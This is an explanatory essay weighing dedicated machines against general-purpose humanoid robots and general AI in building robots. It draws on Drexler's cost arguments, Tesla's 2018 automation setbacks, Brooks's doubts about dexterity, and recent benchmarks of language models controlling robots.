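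Freitas and Gilbreath chose the mass of 100 tons and the time of one year as working assumptions, then checked whether rough estimates for each subsystem were compatible with them. The estimates added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, so the assumed mass is in the right range if the estimates are sound. But the estimate for the machinery that makes parts ran from 137 kilograms to 20.4 tonnes, a factor of about 150, so the design is vaguest about manufacturing, which a self-copying robot factory would depend on most. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers "only crude estimates" and present the design as a proof of principle.

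They estimated that describing the seed might take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. Storage is no longer an obstacle, but someone would still have to write instructions that worked for every process.

More recent self-replicating robots still cannot make their own modules from ore. According to *Self-Concern Across Scales*, such robots still relied on supplied resources as of 2022 and could not make their own materials from scratch. The later Truss Link and lattice experiments also began with finished modules.

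### What a self-copying group has to be able to make

Von Neumann's constructor was universal, meaning that it could build any machine made of its kinds of part. Self-copying follows from this, because the constructor is itself one of those machines. But universality is more than self-copying requires. If $S$ is the set of things that a group of machines $M$ can make, the group needs only

$$M \in S,$$

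together with a way to copy its instructions. Nothing else has to be in $S$.

In the 1950s Lionel and Roger Penrose made simple wooden blocks with interlocking shapes. When someone shakes a tray of loose blocks containing one linked pair, the pair makes loose blocks link up in the same way. The blocks can copy their own arrangement but can't build anything else.

A robot factory would need a much wider range of abilities than the blocks because its parts are so varied, but no single machine needs all those abilities. Jones and colleagues distinguish a device that makes all its own parts from a factory whose machines collectively make all of theirs. In such a factory, each machine can be specialized, as long as the group can make that machine's parts.

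If robots are both the factory's workforce and its product, it also doesn't have to make cars, furniture or anything else besides robots and the equipment that produces them. It would need other products only if its customers wanted them or if it had to sell them to pay for its chips.

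## Do the machines that build robots need to be general-purpose?

A large enough set of dedicated machines could build robots, so the choice between dedicated machines and general-purpose robots depends mainly on cost. A dedicated machine usually does its operation more cheaply, but someone has to design and build it first. Dedicated machines therefore suit parts that a factory makes in huge numbers and rarely changes, while general-purpose robots, if they can do the work, suit small volumes and designs that change often.

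### Drexler's factor of 1,000

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes the case for dedicated machines in *Toward deep automation*. He considers a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A factory could buy 1,000 general-purpose robots that each make whole products, or it could pass every product along a chain of 1,000 simple devices that make one motion each. Drexler supposes that a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast. Its throughput per dollar, compared with the robot's, is then

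$$\frac{10}{1/100} = 1{,}000.$$

Simple machines of this kind already do most of the work in factories, though people seldom call them robots. Drexler regards humanoids as an expensive retrofit for the remaining jobs. He mentions a robot hand that cost €110,000 in 2022, including installation and training.

The two ratios are assumptions, and the result also depends on the devices being busy all the time. If a device works for only a fraction $u$ of the time, while an idle robot can move to another job, the advantage falls to $1{,}000\,u$.

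This makes a large difference at the volumes in which companies now build humanoids. Suppose a device takes half a second per motion and a robot takes five. To keep the device busy, the line would have to turn out a product every half-second, or 63 million a year. UBTECH's stated pace is one humanoid every ten minutes. At that pace the device works for half a second in every 600, so $u$ is about 0.0008 and the advantage is 0.8, making the robot slightly better value. One robot can make 120 motions in ten minutes. If it costs $50,000, the 120 devices it replaces cost $60,000.

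In practice a robot also loses time changing tools and moving between jobs. If that took half its time, the devices would be ahead again, but by less than a factor of two.

Parts are different because each robot contains so many of them. A humanoid with 45 motors, each with a core of 100 thin steel sheets, needs 4,500 sheets. A plant that makes 10,000 such humanoids a year needs 45 million, enough to keep a press that makes one sheet every half second busy 71% of the time. Drexler's advantage would then be about 700-fold, too large for a robot cutting sheets with shears to compete.

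The calculation leaves out the cost of designing the devices and getting them to work together, as well as the effect of breakdowns. If each of 1,000 devices is out of order 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, and any one failure stops the whole chain, the chain runs only 37% of the time. A thousand separate robots with the same reliability would lose 0.1% of their output. Keeping a stock of half-finished products between the devices reduces the problem, but it takes up space and costs money.

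### The case for one robot that does many jobs

Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, says the alternative to millions of robot types is "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who disagrees, quotes the line in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*.

Part of Figure's case for humanoids is that the world is laid out for people. *Robotics Startup Figure Unveils a "Feature-Complete Electromechanical Humanoid" Assistant, Figure 01* quotes the company on doors, tools and stairs, which suit a human body. A humanoid could in principle take over a workstation without anyone moving the shelves. This saves the most money in an existing factory where people do much of the work, and less in a new robot factory, whose owner can arrange the building around any machine.

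Another argument for general-purpose robots is that a single product can sell in large numbers. Adcock told the Associated Press that "we can sell millions of humanoids, billions maybe" (Fortune, 2024). Higher volume usually lowers prices. If the price fell by 20% each time cumulative production doubled, a humanoid that cost $100,000 after the first 10,000 would cost about $23,000 after a million. A dedicated machine that a factory builds once would not become cheaper this way, although its motors and bearings may be mass-produced. Drexler's assumption that a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot is therefore most doubtful if humanoids succeed commercially.

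Robots with the same body can also share training data. Figure says its robots can learn from ordinary video of people because they see and move much as people do. A general-purpose robot keeps its value when the product changes, because it needs only a new program and perhaps a new tool, while a dedicated machine may need rebuilding.

*The Case for General-Purpose Robots Over Special-Purpose Robots*, from the Canadian company Sanctuary AI, compares robots to computers. In it, Geordie Rose, the company's co-founder and former chief executive, recalls that some early computers did only one job, such as calculating the paths of bombs. General-purpose processors were worse at any given calculation but won anyway, because people wanted one machine that could run both spreadsheets and games. Rose concedes that a special-purpose solution is always better for a specific problem.

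That concession matters for factories because, while a household may accept a slower machine that does many things, a factory that repeats one operation all day would lose time on every unit. Rose also explains that special-purpose robots succeed because people can arrange the robots' surroundings so that the same things are always in the same places. People can do this in a factory, so the comparison with processors is more convincing for homes, or for factory jobs that vary.

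Both companies have an interest in the argument. Sourcery's *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure* puts Figure's valuation at $39 billion, which would be hard to justify if humanoids filled only a small niche. Customers are more cautious. The logistics company GXO has agreed to take up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

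### Can humanoids do the jobs that people still do?

A humanoid that can't thread cables or seat connectors leaves the hardest part of the line to people.

Brooks argues that today's humanoids won't learn such dexterity from video. He says machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers had already worked out how to record and transmit them. Speech recognition, for example, relies on signal processing that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, store and play back touch.

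He also cites evidence of how much touch matters. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman needed seven seconds to take a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she needed four times as long, although she could see normally and still had feeling in the rest of her hand.

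Brooks thinks companies are also training the wrong kind of controller, one that reacts only to the latest sensor readings, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He adds that nobody has made a hand with jointed fingers that is strong and durable enough for real industrial use, and that the usual robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s.

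One reader of the essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch holds down a job. Brooks replied that she is a law clerk, and that her dexterity falls well short of what factory work requires. Another reader noted that sceptics once said computers couldn't master language without experience of the things that words refer to. Language models mastered it without that experience, which is a serious problem for any claim that learning must use the same senses as people do. But as the same reader pointed out, language models had the whole internet to learn from, and there is no comparable collection of data on dexterity.

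Hardware has improved since Brooks wrote in September 2025. Figure 03 has touch sensors in its fingertips, and The Robot Report describes a hydraulic hand from Sanctuary AI that can manipulate an object within its grasp. Learned skills have also become more reliable. *Figure's General Purpose Robot*, an admiring account of a visit to the company, reports one error in 67 hours of continuous autonomous work. But the jobs it mentions, kitchen work and organising packages, don't require fitting parts together tightly.

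Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he allows that it may improve markedly. Some of his criticisms are too sweeping. He lists an inability to recharge among humanoids' faults, but UBTECH's Walker S2 changes its own batteries. He is also a competitor, since his company Robust AI sells wheeled robots to warehouses. But few critics have as much experience, because his previous company sold thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies.

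If Brooks is right about dexterity, dedicated machines won't necessarily take over the work that humanoid hands can't do. Many of those jobs, such as routing a limp cable, are hard for dedicated machines too, so people would keep doing them.

Brooks's warning about safety is more relevant to the choice of body. A walking humanoid uses powerful motors to keep its balance, and if it falls, its legs can hit someone hard. Doubling its height multiplies the energy by about eight, and Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size one. If a factory has to fence off its humanoids, it loses much of the benefit of using robots that fit into a human workplace.

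Makers of specialised systems are harsher about the cost of humanoids. In *Beyond the humanoid hype*, Romain Moulin (2025), who runs the warehouse-robot company Exotec, asks whether anyone would choose a humanoid over a dishwasher to wash the dishes. A dishwasher costs about $1,000, while a humanoid cost $50,000 to $250,000 at the time. However, someone still has to load and unload the dishwasher, which is the kind of job humanoid makers want their robots to do. Moulin accepts that humanoids may make sense where tasks vary widely and the space was built for people.

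The chief executive of Bright Machines, which sells automated assembly systems, writes in TechRadar's *Humanoid robots won’t be the future* that a humanoid is overkill for driving a screw into a motherboard, and proposes an arm with a screwdriver and a good navigation system instead. The arm is cheaper than a humanoid, but it isn't a dedicated machine in Drexler's sense, because it could later do other tasks.

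### The volume at which a dedicated line pays

Both cases fit into one formula. Let $F$ be the fixed cost of a line, which covers designing, building, installing and programming it. Let $c$ be the cost of running the line per finished robot, including labour, energy, maintenance and repairs. The robot's own parts cost the same either way, so they drop out. With $d$ for the dedicated line and $g$ for the general-purpose one, the two cost the same when

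$$F_d + c_d\,Q = F_g + c_g\,Q, \qquad \text{so}\quad Q^* = \frac{F_d - F_g}{c_g - c_d}.$$

Suppose the dedicated line costs $50 million plus $500 per robot, and the general-purpose line costs $5 million plus $3,000 per robot. These values are illustrative, not estimates for a real plant. The two lines then cost the same, $59 million, at a break-even volume $Q^*$ of 18,000 robots of one design.

The dedicated line costs far more per robot well below that volume, and far less well above it. For 1,000 robots, about as many Figure 03s as Figure has built so far, each robot would cost $50,500 on the dedicated line and $8,000 on the general-purpose line. For a million robots, the yearly output Tesla plans for Optimus, each would cost $550 on the dedicated line and $3,005 on the general-purpose line.

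| Case | $F_d$ | $F_g$ | $c_d$ | $c_g$ | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $50m | $5m | $500 | $3,000 | 18,000 |
| General-purpose line becomes cheaper to run | $50m | $5m | $500 | $1,500 | 45,000 |
| AI lowers the cost of designing dedicated machines | $20m | $5m | $500 | $3,000 | 6,000 |
| Both changes | $20m | $5m | $500 | $1,500 | 15,000 |

Redesigns matter because each new design restarts the count of robots needed to break even. At 10,000 robots a year, the dedicated line must make the same design for nearly 22 months to break even. If the company replaces the design every year and has to scrap the whole line each time, the line never recovers its cost.

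Some of the dedicated line can usually be reused when the design changes. Suppose that adapting it to a new design costs $20 million and reprogramming the general-purpose line costs $1 million. The dedicated line finishes the first year $20 million behind and then gains $6 million with each new design, so it pulls ahead during the fifth design. A company that expects its design to stabilize soon may reasonably build the dedicated line early, but one that is still replacing nearly every component, as Figure did for its third humanoid, probably shouldn't.

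AI could shift the break-even volume either way. The suspension maker BWI says an AI tool cut its development time from weeks to about an hour (AZoRobotics, *BWI Group Develops AI Tool Cutting Suspension Development Time*, 2026). Similar savings on production machinery would reduce $F_d$, though a factory would still have to build the machines and get them running. *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels* (Daws, 2026) reports that Siemens' latest automation products include AI for checking code, which could make either kind of line cheaper to set up.

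Drexler expects AI to make dedicated machinery much cheaper to design, but an example he added in 2025 supports the case for general-purpose machines. A Chinese company says AI helped it cut the cost of a chess-playing robot arm from $40,000 to $1,000. Cheaper arms reduce the cost of a general-purpose line, which raises the production volume at which a dedicated line becomes the cheaper option.

The formula works better for a single operation than for a whole factory. If each humanoid contains 30 similar reducers, a plant that makes 10,000 humanoids a year needs 300,000 reducers, and a supplier with several customers makes more. So it can make sense for the same company to cut gears with dedicated machines and fit the finished joints together with general-purpose machines or people. FANUC's factories and the newer humanoid plants roughly follow this pattern.

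### Tesla's experience in 2018

Tesla tried to heavily automate production of its Model 3 car. It planned to make 5,000 cars a week, or about 260,000 a year, a volume at which dedicated machinery would normally justify its cost. But at the end of March 2018 it was making 2,020 a week, against a target of 2,500. In *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*, Korosec (2018) reports that the company scrapped a complex network of conveyors that didn't work, and that Musk called the excessive automation his own mistake.

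The clearest example was a machine that placed fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. It used cameras to find and pick up the soft material, but it often missed the mat or misplaced it, and the line stopped. In Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2018 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2018), a transcript of Tesla's call with investors, Musk says that the engineers who kept the machine running cost far more than workers placing the mats by hand. Tesla then tested cars with and without the mats, found no difference in cabin noise and concluded the part was unnecessary.

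The machine's running cost, $c_d$ in the formula, was higher than that of manual work. Producing more units can't make such a machine profitable, because each one adds to the loss. Designers can easily overlook this if they count the wages a machine saves but not the cost of the engineers it needs.

Tesla's trouble with automation seems to have been concentrated in particular tasks. In its letter to shareholders, Tesla (2018) admits to "too much automation too quickly" but names only a few places where it had cut back: parts of the battery module line, part of the material-handling system, and two steps of general assembly. It says that automation worked well in body welding, motor production and most of general assembly, and that full automation would eventually return to the other areas. The company had good reason to play down its failures, but Musk told investors that the almost entirely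 automated body shop could already handle more than 3,000 cars a week.

*Tesla's problem*, published by the business school IMD, attributes the trouble to a neglect of adaptability. That explanation fits the difficulty with the soft mats, but adaptable robots would not have fixed everything, since Tesla had also introduced too much new technology at once and automated the fitting of a useless part. The episode is also only an indirect test of general-purpose robots, because Tesla replaced the failed dedicated machines with people, and a humanoid robot might have struggled with the mats too.

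### Flexible cells and robots on wheels

A factory can use flexible robot cells, which are more adaptable than a chain of single-purpose devices and don't require humanoids. When the product changes, a cell keeps its arms and needs only new tools, fixtures and programs. Cameras reduce the work further because parts no longer have to arrive in exactly the same position. *Inbolt 3D vision runs on Universal Robots’ Gen 7 controller* (Wessling, 2026) describes one such vision system, which customers can use to drive screws, load machine tools and unload pallets.

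Adding this option changes the break-even calculation. Suppose a flexible line costs $12 million to set up and $1,200 per robot. With the earlier values for the other two lines, it is the cheapest of the three for any volume between about 3,900 and 54,000 robots. At 18,000 robots it costs about $34 million, compared with $59 million for either of the others, so a company that considered only those two would overspend by about $25 million whichever it chose.

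Some tasks are too far apart for a fixed arm to reach. In Axios' *Robot industry split over that humanoid look*, executives at ABB and FANUC America, which both sell robot arms, said the solution is usually an arm on a mobile base. Michael Cicco of FANUC America argued that legs are useful for an endless variety of terrain, but that a factory has a finite number of tasks. Melonee Wise, then at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, replied that a humanoid can shift its weight when it picks up something heavy, while an arm on a mobile base becomes unstable.

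Simple mechanics suggests that this objection is real but limited. Leaving aside the weight of the arm and any sudden movement, a base of mass $M$ and half-width $b$ tips over if it holds a load $m$ at a distance $L$ from its centre and

$$m\,(L-b) > M\,b.$$

A 100-kilogram wheeled base that is 60 centimetres wide can hold up to 50 kilograms at a distance of 90 centimetres from its centre without tipping over. Batteries low in the base add stability, and flat factory floors suit wheels. A wheeled base also stays upright when someone presses the emergency stop, which cuts power to the motors and may make a balancing robot fall over. Legs are more useful if the robot has to climb stairs or squeeze through narrow gaps.

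Two arms on such a base can hold a part steady and fit another to it, or carry a box that is too wide for one gripper. Brooks expects robots sold as humanoids to end up with wheels for feet, one to three arms and, in many cases, simple grippers for hands. There is some evidence that upper bodies without legs can last in a factory. One Sawyer, a one-armed robot from Brooks's former company, had run for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory when it shut down in late 2025, while Figure's second humanoid ran for about 1,250 hours at BMW.

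Sanctuary AI has itself moved towards intermediate forms, with an updated strategy of putting its AI on existing and next-generation industrial robots (Sanctuary AI, 2026). In a trial at a car-parts supplier, its system plugged in flexible wires with a success rate above 99.5% and a cycle time of 2.54 seconds. According to Sanctuary AI's *Milestone Roadmap*, the wires shifted about on a moving conveyor, so the task was much closer to the hard parts of robot assembly than picking up boxes is.

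But the trial was short. Humanoid.guide's *Sanctuary AI deploys its Physical AI on industrial robots* reports 313 insertions in 40 minutes, so a success rate above 99.5% means at most one failure. A system with a true failure rate of 1.5% would do that well in about one such trial in twenty. The robot also averaged one insertion every 7.7 seconds, three times the stated cycle time, although it may have spent some of that time waiting for the conveyor. Sanctuary did not publish how long a human worker takes.

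The company now also designs end-effectors for particular tasks, while using the same AI on different bodies. It reports that one policy did the same task on both its Phoenix humanoid and an ordinary Franka arm. If this works for many tasks, companies will be able to pool training data from robots with quite different bodies, and humanoids will lose one of their main advantages.

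## Does the system that runs production need general intelligence?

Someone has to design a factory's machines, program them, order their parts and work out why one has stopped. People still do much of this, even at FANUC. How general a program would have to be to replace these people is a separate question from how general the machines are. One general system could run a factory full of single-purpose machines, and a set of narrow programs could run humanoids.

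General intelligence here means the ability to solve problems in many fields, including ones nobody prepared the system for. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans can, at a competitive cost.

### The argument for a general system

The case for generality has three premises:

1. Making robots from raw materials takes thousands of different processes.
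2. Nobody can foresee all the faults and shortages that will interrupt those processes.
3. Only a general problem-solver can deal with what nobody foresaw.

If all three are true, a fully automated robot industry needs a general problem-solver.

Production clearly involves many processes, but their number alone doesn't require a general system. The US government tables that Binder uses divide the economy into 402 industries, and making a chip alone takes hundreds of steps. Yet the program that runs a gear-cutting machine doesn't need instructions for pressing magnets. No engineer understands every process behind a robot either, and companies coordinate the work through orders and prices.

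In Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar doubt that any single robot will replicate itself. They think it more plausible that a set of factories would replicate itself collectively, with some machines making parts for the machines that make parts for others. Many of the early machines may be humanoids, because most equipment suits human workers, but later ones could take whatever form works best.

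Unforeseen faults are a stronger reason to want generality. A factory can't list the faults it has never seen, but it can estimate how often they will appear. If it has recorded $N$ faults, and $n_1$ of them were the only example of their kind, then the chance that the next fault is of a new kind is roughly

$$\frac{n_1}{N}.$$

The plant in the earlier example has to repair 2,400 robots a year. If each robot has one fault and 120 of those faults occur only once, about 5% of the next faults, or two a week, will be of a new kind. A change of design or supplier would add more.

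The claim that only a general problem-solver can deal with surprises is weaker, because a new fault doesn't always need a new response. A short list of responses covers a great many faults. For example, FANUC's machining cells try again when a camera misses a part, whatever the cause, and a factory can throw away an actuator that fails its test without learning why it failed.

These responses stop working when every unit has the same fault. If a supplier changes its grease and all the reducers run hot, swapping one reducer for another doesn't help, and someone has to work out that the grease is the cause. Similarly, if a motor becomes unavailable, a conventional solver can look for a substitute in a catalogue, but if nothing fits, someone has to redesign the joint. Prepared responses may therefore handle most surprises, but any they can't handle may stop the line.

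### Leaving the rare decisions to people

A factory can call a person when none of its prepared responses works. If each of those 2,400 repairs took an expert one hour, the plant would need little more than one full-time expert. A plant making a million robots a year at the same first-pass yield of 80% would need about 100 experts.

Binder makes a similar calculation for the whole economy. Suppose people still have to do a share $h$ of all tasks and machines do the rest. Displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, so production can grow by a factor of $1/h$ before it runs short of labour. If people keep one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold. The calculation assumes that the displaced workers can do the remaining work, which is doubtful if that work is something like repairing chip-making machines. Binder expects that AI will probably have learned the last tasks by the time growth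 reaches the limit.

Davidson and Hadshar expect that before factories are fully automated, AI will make the decisions and people will do the physical work, because this stage requires progress in AI but not in robot bodies. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that software could follow what they do and advise each of them in real time.

Both arrangements seem practical, but neither refutes the argument that production needs general intelligence. If people solve the unforeseen problems, the factory still relies on general intelligence and isn't fully automated. The reply shows only that a company can get most of the benefit of automation without automating everything. Relying on people works poorly when they can't respond in time, for example if a fault ruins a batch of parts overnight.

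### Many narrow systems instead of one general one

Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that even complete automation would not require a single general system. He calls the alternative Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a limited task, such as translating a text or recognising an image, and some services coordinate others. The most important service is the one that develops new services. It interprets a request, suggests ways to meet it, builds and tests a system, and monitors and upgrades that system.

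Drexler argues that if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can also automate the tasks of AI research, since people do those too. Each improvement then makes the next one easier, without any single program having to rewrite itself.

In a robot factory, for example, a monitoring service might detect that the joints are running hot. A diagnostic service would compare them with earlier joints and trace the problem to the grease. The development service would then train a program whose only task is to check each delivery of grease, test it on stored samples and deploy it.

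Keeping the developer separate from its products has advantages. A grease checker doesn't need the computing power or knowledge required to invent other programs. Engineers can test it thoroughly before using it, and the test results remain valid because the program doesn't change itself. The developer can also learn from many factories at once, as the makers of self-driving cars pool data from their vehicles. Drexler considers this arrangement safer than relying on one agent that modifies itself.

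A weakness of Drexler's proposal is that a narrow service can miss a fault that involves several processes. For example, the service that runs the gear cutter and the one that orders the grease may both miss a fault that involves the two processes together. A thousand processes form 499,500 pairs, and although most pairs don't affect each other, nobody knows in advance which ones will. The proposal allows for services with broad knowledge that coordinate the rest, but the more of the factory such a service has to cover, the less narrow it is.

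### Is such a collection already general?

Drexler accepts that automated service development is general intelligence in his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). His disagreement with people who expect AGI is therefore mainly about how to organise the capability.

The distinction that matters for a factory is whether the collection can extend itself. Let $A$ be the set of tasks that the services can do, and $R$ the set that production requires. The factory runs without people as long as

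$$R \subseteq A.$$

An unforeseen fault adds a task to $R$ that may not be in $A$. If it isn't, a fixed collection can't do the task, however large the collection is. A collection with a development service can try to add the missing task to $A$. If it could do this for every task that production might require, it would be general in the sense the argument needs. It would not have to be a single program, or be able to write novels or give legal advice. Full automation therefore still needs a general problem-solver, even if it takes the form that Comprehensive AI Services describes.

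In *Toward deep automation*, Drexler argues that the crucial ability is designing the machines that make products, and that controlling robots matters less. Computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers can already make one-off parts with little labour once they have a program. AI could design a product together with the machines that make it and the surroundings those machines work in, using only shapes that the available tools can produce.

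Someone would still have to assemble the new machines from their one-off parts. Drexler thinks this assembly is among the hardest work to automate but also among the least important to automate, because it is infrequent and people can do it. If production had to grow enormously, mass-producing the production machines would become practical too.

Von Neumann's constructor could build any machine from a description, and Drexler's design system would write the descriptions. The design system would need a wide range of knowledge, since the machines needed to make a robot include furnaces, chemical plants and the equipment that prints chips. If Drexler is right, tests of how well AI moves a robot's hands don't measure the most important ability, which is designing machines.

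There is less evidence about that ability. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes computer models of a car transmission and a circuit board. GPT-6 Astra, a language model released in September 2026, made them for an OpenAI demonstration. A drawing of a transmission shows where the gears go but not whether they would survive the load. In the quadcopter and line-following tests described earlier, the older GPT-5.5 chose components that failed the engineering checks every time it worked without a solver.

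### From remote work to physical work

Binder considers an AI that can do every job a person can do remotely, including mechanical engineering and animation. Binder argues that mastering all of these jobs would require spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and continual learning, and that a system with those skills could also operate machinery.

Binder doesn't expect hardware to prevent this. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. In all these cases, the machine could do skilled work because someone competent was sending the commands.

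This history is good evidence that hardware is adequate for the tasks people have done remotely. It is less certain that an AI able to do remote jobs could also control machines, because that depends on what counts as a remote job. If operating a crane from another room counts, the claim is true almost by definition, but AI will take longer to be able to do all remote jobs. If only office work counts, the argument depends on whether skill at a computer carries over to robots.

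*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, provides some evidence that the system running production needs general intelligence. Across 21 language models, those with better coding scores were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But the two leaders, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, control robots much better than expected from their coding scores. Playground believes that AI companies are now training their models specifically for robots, although its data can't confirm this. If they are, coding ability doesn't account for all of the models' skill with robots. The extra training must also have been effective, because these two models now rank above every dedicated robot-control system in Playground's index.

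### How well general models control robots now

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

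The task most like factory work was fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 75% would do that only about once in 18 such tests, so the real rate is probably higher. But ten attempts are too few to tell whether the model makes one error in 20 or one in 1,000, and building a robot with hundreds of assembly steps requires the lower error rate. The models did worse on household tasks. Together they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none managed to leave any laundry in the washing machine.

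Tests on physical robots show a similar range. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, GPT-6 Astra controlled eight robot platforms without demonstrations of the tasks. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports a smaller test with a robot arm.

| Test | Model | Best result shown | Worst result shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis (simulation) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Fitting a part onto a cart, 10 of 10 | Loading laundry, 0 of 10 |
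| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) | GPT-6 Astra | Picking up and placing rigid objects, 17 of 18 | Inserting a plug, 0 of 11 |
| 机器之心 | GPT-6 Astra | Putting a block in a bowl, 19 of 20 | Fitting a puzzle piece into its slot, 2 of 20 |

The failures with the plug and the puzzle piece matter most for building robots, since both tasks need a tight fit. The conveyor result may be better because the model is newer, the fit was easier or the robot was simulated.

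量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on tests by the robotics company XDOF, in which a physical two-armed robot tried each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts on average, more than double the 19.6% that GPT-6 Astra achieved two months earlier. It also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in this test before. Soft materials like these pose some of the same difficulties as a robot's cables.

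Tests of the same models give a first indication of how well a general problem-solver deals with surprises. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the RoboDojo benchmark roughly tripled in simulation when the model had up to ten times the usual number of steps. The model often detected that an action had failed and tried something else. Physical robots can't retry so freely, because they may damage themselves or drop a part out of reach.

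The model was also bad at checking its own work. In one episode, a mug's handle overlapped a peg in the camera image and the model concluded that the mug was hanging there, but the mug ended up on the table. In another, the model hung up a pair of headphones, then pulled them off the stand while adjusting them. A system that made such mistakes while running a factory would approve faulty robots and damage some that were already built correctly.

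### Touch, speed and data

Rodney Brooks's objection that dexterity depends on touch applies to this software as much as to humanoids. Binder replies that amputees farm and weld using split-hook prostheses, which have no sense of touch. This comparison is imperfect because a wearer can still feel the hook pull on the rest of the arm.

A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, but found that robots from the company Physical Intelligence do both with cameras alone. People steer the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings. This suggests that some precise work doesn't require touch when a model has been trained on the task. GPT-6 Astra, which had no recordings to learn from, failed every plug insertion.

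Cameras help only if they can see the point of contact. When GPT-6 Astra tried to put a flower in a vase with one arm, the gripper's camera couldn't see the opening and the flower fell beside the vase. With two arms, the model moved the free arm until its camera could see the opening, then put the flower in. It had received no demonstration of this. The argument for generality is that a production system needs to solve unfamiliar problems like this one.

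Speed is a more serious limit for robots that have to balance. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The models they tested managed one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Usually, a fast, specialised controller keeps the robot upright while the language model decides where it should go. An arm bolted to the floor can wait for a command without falling, so in much of a factory a slow model mainly adds cost.

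Robotics also has no source of data comparable to the text on the internet. *The Industrial Explosion* gives the expense of gathering physical data as one reason to expect AI to automate office work first. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* reports that the company Generalist has people wear pincers that record their movements as they do manual work. Generalist says it has collected over half a million hours of data this way, compared with the 10,000 hours used to train the earlier vision-language-action model.

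General models can manage with less task-specific training. On four simulated humanoid tasks, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 70.8% to 90.8% when it could first study demonstrations and write itself notes, with no change to its weights. The notes helped less when the new task differed from the demonstrations. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports that general-purpose agents need no demonstrations for tasks in which planning is the main difficulty, which do not include tight insertions.

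### Combining general and specialised systems

Roboticists disagree about whether general models will replace specialised ones. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could both reason and move a robot well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton replied that Astra is too slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board, so a robot would still need a small model in case its connection failed.

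So far, general models are better than specialised controllers at understanding a task but often worse at carrying it out. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a simulated comparison in which four language models beat specialised controllers at following instructions and at spatial understanding. All four lost to a specialised controller at complicated movements such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly until it received a hint to use the handles.

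Combining the two kinds of system can work better than using either alone, but the connection between them matters. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested several arrangements on RoboDojo:

| Arrangement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Specialised controller alone | 6.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra sets goals, the controller carries them out unchecked | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra checks and corrects the controller's proposed movements | 25.8% |
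| The same, with notes from demonstrations | 54.2% |

Having a general model pass goals to a narrow controller worked no better than leaving the controller alone. Performance improved when the general model could see what the controller was about to do and change it. This supports Drexler's idea of a system made from different parts, but it also shows that the parts need to share detailed information. Berman and colleagues found that supervision can also do harm. The older language models they tested ruined most of a trained controller's performance. The best recent ones still made it slightly worse overall, although they helped with tasks the controller couldn't do alone.

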